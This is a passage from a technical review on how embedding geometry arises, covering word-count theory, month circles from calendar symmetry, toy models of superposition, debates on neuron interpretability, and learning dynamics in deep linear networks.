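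Word2vec's abilities were already known, so this was a retrodiction, but a strong one: the formula uses only the word counts and the weighting of the pairs, and nobody adjusted it to fit the embeddings. Its main weakness is that it depends on a special weighting. For an arbitrary weighting, nobody knows which approximation training reaches, and computing the best one is intractable in general.

### Why king − man + woman gives queen

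The most famous property of word embeddings is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". The formula above reproduces this numerically but doesn't explain it. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derived it in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* by treating each word as a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, coded as $+1$ or $-1$. They assume that each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby.

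In the simplest version, both values of each attribute are equally common. If two words share attribute $k$, their probability of appearing together is multiplied by $1+s_k$, and if they differ, by $1-s_k$. The number $s_k$ measures how strongly the attribute affects a word's surroundings. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \delta + \sum_{k=1}^{d}\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\,\alpha_j^k,\qquad \gamma_k = \frac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

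Here $\alpha_i^k$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$, and $\delta$ is the same for every pair. The sum is a dot product between vectors of the form $(\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,\alpha^1,\dots,\sqrt{\gamma_d}\,\alpha^d)$. So a word's embedding is its list of attributes, with each coordinate scaled according to the strength of that attribute.

With two attributes, male and royal, "king" is $(\sqrt{\gamma_1},\sqrt{\gamma_2})$, "man" is $(\sqrt{\gamma_1},-\sqrt{\gamma_2})$ and "woman" is $(-\sqrt{\gamma_1},-\sqrt{\gamma_2})$. King minus man plus woman is then $(-\sqrt{\gamma_1},\sqrt{\gamma_2})$, which is "queen". This result is exact in the model, however strong or weak each attribute is.

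The logarithm is essential. Without it, the matrix also has eigenmodes for products of attributes, such as male times royal, and these spoil the analogies as the number of dimensions grows. Embeddings of Wikipedia text behave in the same way, with better analogies when they come from the logarithm. (Korchinski's team added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm. This removes the infinite entries that ruin the plain PMI approximation.)

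The model also explains a puzzling result from 2020. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing both members of pairs such as king and queen, and the analogies still worked. According to Korchinski and colleagues, this is because the deleted pairs are a tiny part of the evidence. The position of "queen" depends on its relationship with every other word, including but not limited to "king". With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the table. Each word has one counterpart that differs only in gender, so the deletion changes just 256 entries. If each changes by about 1, no eigenvalue can move by more than $\sqrt{256} = 16$. The eigenvalue for gender is $256\,\gamma_k$, which grows faster with vocabulary size than this limit does.

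When the team blanked out the matching pairs in Wikipedia's table of counts, accuracy barely fell. The analogies also held in simulations with noise and with 85% of the possible words missing. Real vocabulary is less tidy than this model, because a word such as "bank" has several meanings and some attributes form hierarchies. The team set out to explain regularities that other researchers had already reported, so these successes are retrodictions too.

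The linear representation hypothesis assumes that attributes correspond to directions. For word embeddings, this follows from the model because each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. The derivation also suggests that exceptions are likely among the many properties that aren't yes-or-no.

### Why the months form a circle

One such property is the time of year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start by observing that how often two months appear together in text, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. January and February, for example, are about as closely associated as November and December. They call this translation symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount barely changes how closely they are associated.

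Suppose $n$ words are evenly spaced around a cycle, and let $C(m)$ be the entry of $M^\star$ for two words that are $m$ steps apart. Every row of the table then contains the same numbers, shifted by one place from the row above. Whatever those numbers are, the eigenmodes are waves. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave that goes around the cycle $k$ times gives

$$\sum_{m=0}^{n-1} C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi k(j+m)}{n} = \lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{n},\qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi km}{n}$$

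The sine terms drop out because $m$ steps forward and $m$ steps back have the same $C$. A sine wave that goes around $k$ times has the same eigenvalue, so the two waves come as a pair. Scaled to unit length and multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, they give word $j$ the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{n},\;\sin\frac{2\pi kj}{n}\right)$$

which are points on a circle. For $k=1$, the words go around it once, in calendar order.

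An invented example with the four seasons is small enough to work by hand. Let a season's entry with itself be 1, with either neighbor 0.4, and with the opposite season −0.2. The eigenvalues are

$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda_0 &= 1+0.4-0.2+0.4 = 1.6\\
\lambda_1 &= 1+0+0.2+0 = 1.2\\
\lambda_2 &= 1-0.4-0.2-0.4 = 0\\
\lambda_3 &= 1+0+0.2+0 = 1.2
\end{aligned}$$

The mode with eigenvalue 1.6 is the same for all four seasons. Centering the embeddings, by subtracting their average, removes it. The remaining pair has a squared radius of $2\times1.2/4 = 0.6$, so the seasons form a square:

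$$\text{winter }(0.77,\,0),\quad \text{spring }(0,\,0.77),\quad \text{summer }(-0.77,\,0),\quad \text{autumn }(0,\,-0.77)$$

Adding back the constant part, which contributes $1.6/4 = 0.4$ to every dot product, recovers the original entries. The dot product is $0+0.4 = 0.4$ for winter and spring, and $-0.6+0.4 = -0.2$ for winter and summer.

With twelve months, several waves have nonzero eigenvalues. In Wikipedia, the association between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. The team describes this with a parameter $\sigma$, which it fits to the word counts and not to the embeddings. The amplitude of the wave that goes around $k$ times is then approximately proportional to

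$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2k^2}}$$

Slow waves are therefore larger than fast ones. The two largest coordinates give the circle. The next one rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into the shape of a Pringles chip. Historical years don't repeat, so their embeddings lie on an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

Researchers had already observed circles, open curves and ripples in language models, and had described them separately. The new theory derives them all from one assumption about text. It is descriptive about the text, since it measures the symmetry without deriving it from how people write, and mechanistic about the embeddings. (Work on superposition has produced the month circle in another way, with small autoencoders.)

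### What the theory predicted beyond the circle

Karkada and colleagues list two predictions of their theory as new. The first is that plotting any two of the embeddings' leading coordinates against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that a point traces when it swings at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Wikipedia embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 trace such curves, with kinks around the two world wars, where the assumption of symmetry is less accurate because so many articles discuss those years. Embeddings of the 365 calendar dates also trace Lissajous curves.

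The theory's other new prediction is about the error of a linear readout that recovers a year or a place on a map from its embedding. If the readout uses only the $r$ largest coordinates, its squared error should fall in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving the error should therefore take twice as many coordinates for years and four times as many for places. The error arises because the readout approximates a straight line with a sum of waves, and the $r$ coordinates leave out the faster waves needed for an exact fit.

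The team tested this on the years 1900 to 2020, fitting readouts to 60 randomly chosen years. The error on those years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the years held back for testing rose sharply when the readout had about 60 coordinates, enough to fit the 60 training years exactly. This is a common effect that the theory doesn't cover.

Both predictions are more specific than "the months will form a circle", and both could have failed. But the same team derived and tested them, and published the predictions and results together, so readers can't check that the predictions came before the tests.

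The team also found that the circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. They edited the table of counts so that every pair of months appeared together exactly as often as expected by chance. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The team's summary describes the edit as removing all sentences that mention two months, but deleting whole sentences would also have removed the months' links to other words in them.

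The symmetry argument alone wouldn't have predicted that the circle survives. In its simplest form it assumes as many dimensions as the table needs, so the embeddings would reproduce the blank entries. The team explains this with an argument like the one for analogies. Many words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If each word becomes more or less common with the time of year $t$, the association between any two seasonal words depends on the gap between their seasons. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves then grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only $12\times12 = 144$ entries.

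Further experiments support this explanation. When the team kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the links between months still blank, the months again formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months appeared in no clear order. In tests with larger groups of added words, seasonal words restored the geometry better than random ones.

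Because the theory starts from the word counts, one can change them and recalculate to see which parts of the text the circle depends on. A description of the finished embeddings could not have shown this. The explanation still came after the fact, since the team treats the circle's survival as a surprising observation that needed explaining.

### How closely language models match

Language models process whole passages, so a theory about pairs of words might not apply to them. Karkada and colleagues compared the theory's predictions with activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, much as predicted. For US states, the leading modes varied gradually across the map.

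The comparison between predicted and observed shapes is mostly visual, with no score for how well they agree. Even for word embeddings, the theory usually gets the overall size of the waves wrong, though it gets their frequencies and relative sizes approximately right. The simple version of the theory assumes that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half are negative.

The team left "May" out when calculating the axes for word embeddings because it can also be a verb. For the states, the team ignored Gemma's largest mode, which mainly separated names with two tokens, such as West Virginia, from the others. In Gemma, "May" was out of place when the prompt contained only the month, but moved toward its proper place on the circle in later layers when the prompt made clear that it was a month. A theory that gives each word one fixed vector can't explain this shift.

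### Other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry. A mathematical group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as shifts around the calendar or rotations of a sphere. The theorem covers any family of words in which applying the same move to any two of them leaves their association unchanged. The coordinates of the embeddings must then come from a known list of basic patterns for that group. For calendar shifts, these patterns are sine and cosine waves. The word counts determine only the size of each pattern, and so which ones dominate.

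Storan and colleagues compared the predicted and actual positions of month names in a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, versus 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

Their most original test used 371 chorales by Bach, with chords in place of words. Music theorists have long studied two operations on the 24 major and minor chords: transposition, which shifts every note by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. If these operations leave the associations between chords unchanged, the table of associations needs only 19 numbers instead of 300. In Bach's music, those 19 numbers captured 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords captured nearly as much.

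The theorem then predicts that major and minor chords lie on two interleaved circles of equal radius. In the strongest plane, each semitone corresponds to a turn of 150°. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbors and form the circle of fifths. The predicted and actual positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Other researchers had already found this circle in embeddings of popular songs, so the derivation explains a known pattern using a new dataset.

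Earlier in 2026, Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that some large language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere resembling the night sky. Storan's team also explained this result. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the theorem implies that the sphere is the simplest pattern and that there are also finer patterns, called higher spherical harmonics. These are the sphere's equivalent of the faster waves for months. The team looked for them in the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released, and found them in the expected order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the cosine similarity was 0.92 for the sphere and 0.73 for the next set of patterns. Shuffling the objects reduced these to 0.12 and 0.17.

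This comes closer to a prediction about large language models than anything in the work on months, because it predicts what else the activations should contain besides the known sphere. However, Storan and colleagues didn't have the models' training data and checked the symmetry only in the activations, so their test doesn't show that word counts produced the symmetry.

They looked for that link in old astronomy books. In four of 24 books, word counts followed distances in the sky, and embeddings from those four had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the true sphere, compared with 0.22 by chance. Selecting books whose counts already followed these distances makes the result less surprising, though it doesn't guarantee a sphere. In simulations, matching the language model took about 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind.

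### What word counts leave out

A table of word-pair counts discards most of a sentence's meaning. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contribute identical counts. A language model has to distinguish them, so it must also learn from longer patterns.

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) analyze a table closer to what language models learn from. It has a row for each possible next word and a column for each context, which is the entire preceding text. Each entry records whether the word ever follows that context in the training data. The trained vectors approximately factorize a centered version of this table, in which the strongest patterns often correspond to recognizable concepts. In a small set of sentences about living things, the strongest pattern separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals from other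 animals.

This table keeps word order, but the theory assumes that training can set the vector for each context directly, and it leaves out the network that computes the vector from the words. A context that never appeared in training has no column in the table, so the theory doesn't define a vector for it. The analysis also assumes at least as many dimensions as words, while Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

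Predicting the geometry perfectly wouldn't be enough to predict behavior. Other researchers have found that language models use the month circle to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November, but whether a particular model answers correctly also depends on the circuits that use the circle. Karkada and colleagues regard those circuits as the subject of a separate research program. The successful derivations also concern families of words with an obvious arrangement, such as a calendar, a map or a musical scale, while concepts like honesty and harmfulness have no obvious arrangement from which to start.

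## What do toy models of superposition predict, and do real networks agree?

Toy models of superposition apply to features with no obvious arrangement. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in networks small enough to inspect completely, using artificial data so that they knew the true features. They took the features as given and asked how training would arrange them, depending on how often each was active and how much it mattered.

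### Features through a bottleneck

The network compresses a list $x$ of $n$ feature values into $d$ numbers, where $d$ is smaller than $n$, and then reconstructs the list:

$$h = Wx,\qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. Each feature is active with probability $p$ and then has a random value between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. A feature is sparse if $p$ is small. Training reduces the loss

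$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-\hat x_i)^2\Big]$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ costs. For a single feature, the reconstruction is

$$\hat x_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Without the ReLU, representing more than $d$ features would never help, and the best network would keep only the $d$ directions in which the data vary most. The ReLU makes some interference harmless. If feature $i$ is inactive and the other features push its output below zero, the ReLU sets the output to zero, which is the correct value. A negative bias $b_i$ also removes small positive interference, but it makes the output too low when the feature is active.

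One of the first experiments in "Toy Models of Superposition" trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. With sparser data, it represented more features, at first by pointing pairs of them in opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first.

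### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose there are two equally important features and one dimension. With opposite directions, $W = (1,-1)$, and no bias, the network stores $h = x_1 - x_2$ and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6 on average, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected error is

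$$2\cdot p^2\cdot\tfrac16 = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the other, which is $p/2$. The expected error is then the variance of the lost feature:

$$\frac{p}{3} - \Big(\frac{p}{2}\Big)^2 = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing the dimension gives the smaller error when $p$ is below $4/7$. At $p = 0.1$, the errors are 0.0033 for sharing and 0.031 for dropping a feature. The gap is large because sharing causes error only when both features are active, while dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature is active.

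Importance moves the boundary. If the second feature has importance $I$, less than 1, the same comparison favors sharing when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

For a second feature that is a tenth as important as the first, this means that $p$ is below 0.16. At the boundary, the best weights jump from $(1,0)$ to $(1,-1)$ instead of turning gradually, because each arrangement has its own error curve and the two curves cross there. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found abrupt changes much like the calculated ones.

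Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that these calculations compare only a few candidate arrangements. In a comment published with the original paper, Tom McGrath described another, for a network with no bias. If both features are important and often active, training can give them the same direction, with $W$ close to $(1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$. Each output is then the average of the two values. The expected error is again $p/3 - p^2/4$, but the network doesn't need a bias to supply the mean.

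### Pentagons and tetrahedra

The most striking results came from networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2/\|w_i\|^4}$$

The sum is over the other features. A feature perpendicular to all of them has a sum of zero, so $D_i = 1$. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, have pairwise overlaps of $-1/2$, so each feature has $D_i = 1/(1+\frac14+\frac14) = 2/3$, which is two dimensions divided among three features.

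The measured fractions clustered at a few values. Over a wide range of sparsity, the most common was 1/2, which corresponds to pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. Other features had 2/3 (triangles), 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/5 (pentagons) or 3/8 (square antiprisms, which have eight corners in three dimensions). The features had split into small groups, each forming a regular shape in its own few dimensions, perpendicular to the other groups.

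A simplified version of the loss explains the shapes. If the data are so sparse that only one feature is active at a time, and all directions have the same length, then only the overlaps between directions affect the error. Minimizing that error resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons settle on a sphere when they repel one another. Splitting the features into perpendicular groups limits how many can interfere at once. The jumps also appear during training. In one network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, individual features moved abruptly from one fraction to another, and the loss fell suddenly when they did.

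Such shapes make some combinations of features impossible to recover. With a triangle, a single active feature is recovered perfectly, but the three feature directions add up to zero. Shi and colleagues note that three equally active features therefore produce the same $h$ as no active features, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Training still produces the triangle because this combination is rare in the data.

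Elhage and colleagues suspected that the detailed shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model, and Shi and colleagues confirm that they depend on the loss. A related model with a quadratic loss, which Adam Scherlis and colleagues published in 2022, tends to put its shared features in one large group, whereas the ReLU network forms small polytopes. The quadratic model's condition for sharing is also different. For features with mean zero, the average fourth power of a feature's value must be more than three times the square of its variance. If a feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with total probability $p$ and otherwise zero, the average fourth power is $1/p$ times the squared variance, so sharing can help only when $p$ is below 1/3. In both models, sparsity encourages sharing, but they differ in how much sparsity is needed and how the shared features are arranged.

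### Predictions about attacks and comparisons

Superposition should also make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that causes a large error. An attacker can make tiny changes to many features that overlap with feature 1, and the interference adds up in output 1. Without superposition, only a change in feature 1 would affect that output. Suppose feature 1 overlaps 100 others by 0.2 each. Ignoring the ReLU, the best-chosen change of a given length can then move output 1 $\sqrt{1+100\times0.2^2}\approx 2.2$ times as far as it could without the overlaps.

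Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy networks, with attacks one tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as long as the input. The link is therefore causal in both directions in the toy model. If it also held in real networks, robust networks should perform somewhat worse and be easier to interpret, and an attack designed for one network should often work on another. Researchers had already reported such patterns, and other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition, so the team was reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in practice.

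Toy models also predict that two networks can contain the same features and still appear dissimilar. Researchers often test whether two networks represent the same things by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if two networks contain exactly the same $n$ features but compress them into $d$ dimensions in unrelated ways, the standard similarity scores are only about $d/n$. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, two such networks would score roughly 0.1. A pair that shares only some of its features can score higher if it compresses them less.

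Simulations matched the formula closely. In pretrained image and language models, features estimated with sparse autoencoders were more similar across models than the raw activations were. This is the direction the theory predicts, but it doesn't test the formula, because nobody knows how many features a real model has, and two models with similar architectures and training may compress their features in related ways.

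### Clusters and circles in real text

Language models don't seem to arrange related features in regular polytopes. Instead, researchers have found circles of months and weekdays, and clusters of features with related meanings. In the toy model with independent features, related directions should have no special reason to be close. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) attribute the mismatch to correlations between words in real text, because interference between correlated words can be helpful.

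In the two-feature case, suppose the two words always appear together, each with value 1, and the network has one dimension. Giving them opposite directions no longer works, because $h = 1-1 = 0$ whenever the words are present. If they instead point the same way, each with weight $1/\sqrt2$, each output is $\frac12\cdot1+\frac12\cdot1 = 1$, which is the correct value, and half of it comes from the other word.

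The same thing happens with more features. For a network without a ReLU, the best $W^\top W$ is a projection $P$ onto the $d$ directions of greatest variation. If correlations confine the data to those directions, then $Px = x$, and the interference on feature $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}\,x_j = (1-P_{ii})\,x_i$$

The interference is proportional to the feature's own value, so it completes the reconstruction instead of disturbing it. Real text meets this condition only approximately, so a ReLU is still useful for removing the leftover interference, which could otherwise make absent words look present.

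The solution that uses correlations also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its directions add up to the number of dimensions, $d$. If the network instead relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each represented feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the total is about the number of features, $n$. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total would be about 1,000 for the first solution and 10,000 for the second. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, therefore favors the first, especially when the bottleneck is tight.

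Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features that were correlated like the months of the year. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. With 6 to 10, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With 12, it gave every feature its own direction. The arrangement therefore depended on both the data and the amount of compression.

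They then trained the ReLU autoencoder from the original toy model on Wikipedia text. Each example recorded only which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, into groups such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the team added weight decay. With 1,000 dimensions, the months lay on a circle, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months in which they are common. A linear readout recovered which months were present with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The derivation from word counts explains the same circle by the symmetry of the calendar.

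The network relies on context to reconstruct individual words. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the output for "Christmas" was about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" supplied much of the rest, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test examples that contained "Christmas". The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" alone, but it did reasonably well when related words were present. If those words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU usually kept the output for "Beatles" at zero.

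Helpful interference adds to the original account without replacing it. In an 800-dimensional network, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words with an $R^2$ of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached this level only with a nonlinear readout, so filtering still mattered for most of the recovered words.

The network and the form of the loss were the same as in the 2022 work, so the change of data produced the clusters, and weight decay strengthened them. The polytope calculation was correct for independent features, but it would have given the wrong geometry for a language model because its features are correlated. Elhage and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They expected real superposition to be less uniform, and in their own tests, correlated features could lie side by side or merge. But those tests used small groups of features with simple correlations, which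 are very different from the correlations among 10,000 words.

The newer model explains clusters and circles that researchers had already found, so its main success is a retrodiction. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and again found clusters and a circle of months. However, the transformer's task was to list the words that had already appeared in a passage, which is much closer to the autoencoder's task than to predicting the next word. The team doesn't yet have a complete theory of when a network will use correlations and when it will filter interference.

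Some shapes form because the task requires them, even without correlations in the data. In another experiment, a network learned to answer questions about the compass direction of one US city from another. The team arranged the data so that no two cities were correlated, but the network's representations still contained a map because it needed the cities' coordinates to answer. Keeping only the two directions for the coordinates left accuracy at 93%, compared with 98% for the intact network, while removing them reduced it to 22%. A familiar shape in a network's activations therefore isn't enough to identify what produced it.

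Reliance on correlations suggests that a network will have more trouble with unusual combinations, which lack the familiar context it depends on. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas in July". The low output for "Christmas" on its own is consistent with this prediction, but the bag-of-words experiments don't establish whether large language models make such mistakes.

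### Are individual neurons understandable after all?

Superposition became popular partly because it seemed to explain why individual neurons were hard to understand. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with its own nonlinear function. Many neurons appeared to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The basic toy model has no neurons in its compressed layer, since one can rotate $h$ freely without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues created neurons by adding a ReLU to that layer. With 10 features and 5 neurons, each neuron represented one feature with dense data and several with sparse data.

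In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the networks that had inspired the idea. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the standard example in 2019, in an image classifier called InceptionV1. A feature for cars seemed to be spread across unrelated neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, nearly all the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

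Cammarata also trained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and didn't combine unrelated ones. This conflicts with the toy model for independent features, in which nothing favors putting related features together. It fits fairly well with the bag-of-words results, in which a tighter bottleneck made related words share directions. So the evidence counts more against the assumption of independence than against the idea that features share dimensions.

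Cammarata roughly estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as a single concept. A neuron whose positive and negative activations mean different things can also count as two poles with one job each. In the toy model, two features that share a dimension with opposite signs are the simplest case of superposition, so a high share of single-job poles is compatible with some superposition.

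Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had earlier reached a related conclusion in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the entries of sparse autoencoders. In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model on each pass, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and the team acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic.

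That degree of sparsity may be unusual. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss. In Gemma 3, the share needed per token fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easier to understand, an explanation of one prediction may have to mention more of them.

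In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons do instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

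These findings mainly affect the claim that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real networks, which already had weak support. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons don't by themselves show superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features have directions perpendicular to each other but at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. In 2024, Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed that random initialization can also leave several features on one neuron, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

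The findings don't affect the toy model's mathematics. They also leave open whether superposition occurs in the residual stream, the list of activations that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The residual stream has no neurons, and it typically has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the directions for tokens can't all be perpendicular. Showing superposition in the full sense would also require recovering more features than there are dimensions. A poor result from a linear readout wouldn't rule out superposition. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two features are either 0 or 1 and share a dimension with opposite signs, no linear readout can exceed an $R^2$ of 0.5. A ReLU readout reaches 0.89 when each feature is active 10% of the time.

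Readable neurons might still be more useful for safety than a correct theory of superposition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. But this kind of auditing requires a finished model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters responds to Goodfire's work by returning to an early goal of mechanistic interpretability, anticipating safety problems in models that nobody has built yet.

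## What can theories of training predict about what a network learns, and when?

Before a network is trained, a theorist can predict what it will learn only from the data, the architecture and the learning rule. Word-count theory and toy models of superposition mainly predict what the network will have learned by the end of training. Theories of training dynamics, which describe how a network's weights change step by step, also predict what it will learn first and how long learning will take.

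### A network that learns in steps

The simplest case is a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions, whose output is $\hat y = W_2W_1x$. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but its learning curve isn't simple because its two layers multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gives a formula for the curve. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies that formula to how children learn concepts.

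Suppose the network receives the name of an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties. If the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variance, the data affect training only through the table of correlations between items and properties. This table is a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of items with a pattern of properties, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together. If the initial weights are small and already aligned with these patterns, the modes don't affect one another. Each has one weight $a$ in the first layer and one weight $b$ in the second, and the network has learned it when the product $u = ab$ reaches $s$. Gradient descent on the squared error $\frac12(s-ab)^2$ gives

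$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-u),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-u)$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale and is longer when the learning rate is lower. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u) = 2u\,(s-u)$$

Growth is slow at first because each weight changes in proportion to the other and both are small. It then speeds up, and levels off near $s$. Starting from $u_0$, the mode reaches half its strength at

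$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

For $u_0 = 0.01$, this is about $0.75\tau$ for a mode with $s = 4$ and $2.3\tau$ for one with $s = 1$. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has only 4% of its final strength. In a single-layer network, the equation would be $\tau\,du/dt = s-u$, and both modes, starting from zero, would be half learned after $0.69\tau$. So the second layer causes the modes to be learned one after another. If $u_0$ is 100 times smaller, the half-learning times grow to $1.3\tau$ and $4.6\tau$, but the strong mode still takes only $0.55\tau$ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength. A smaller initial value therefore makes each step look more sudden.

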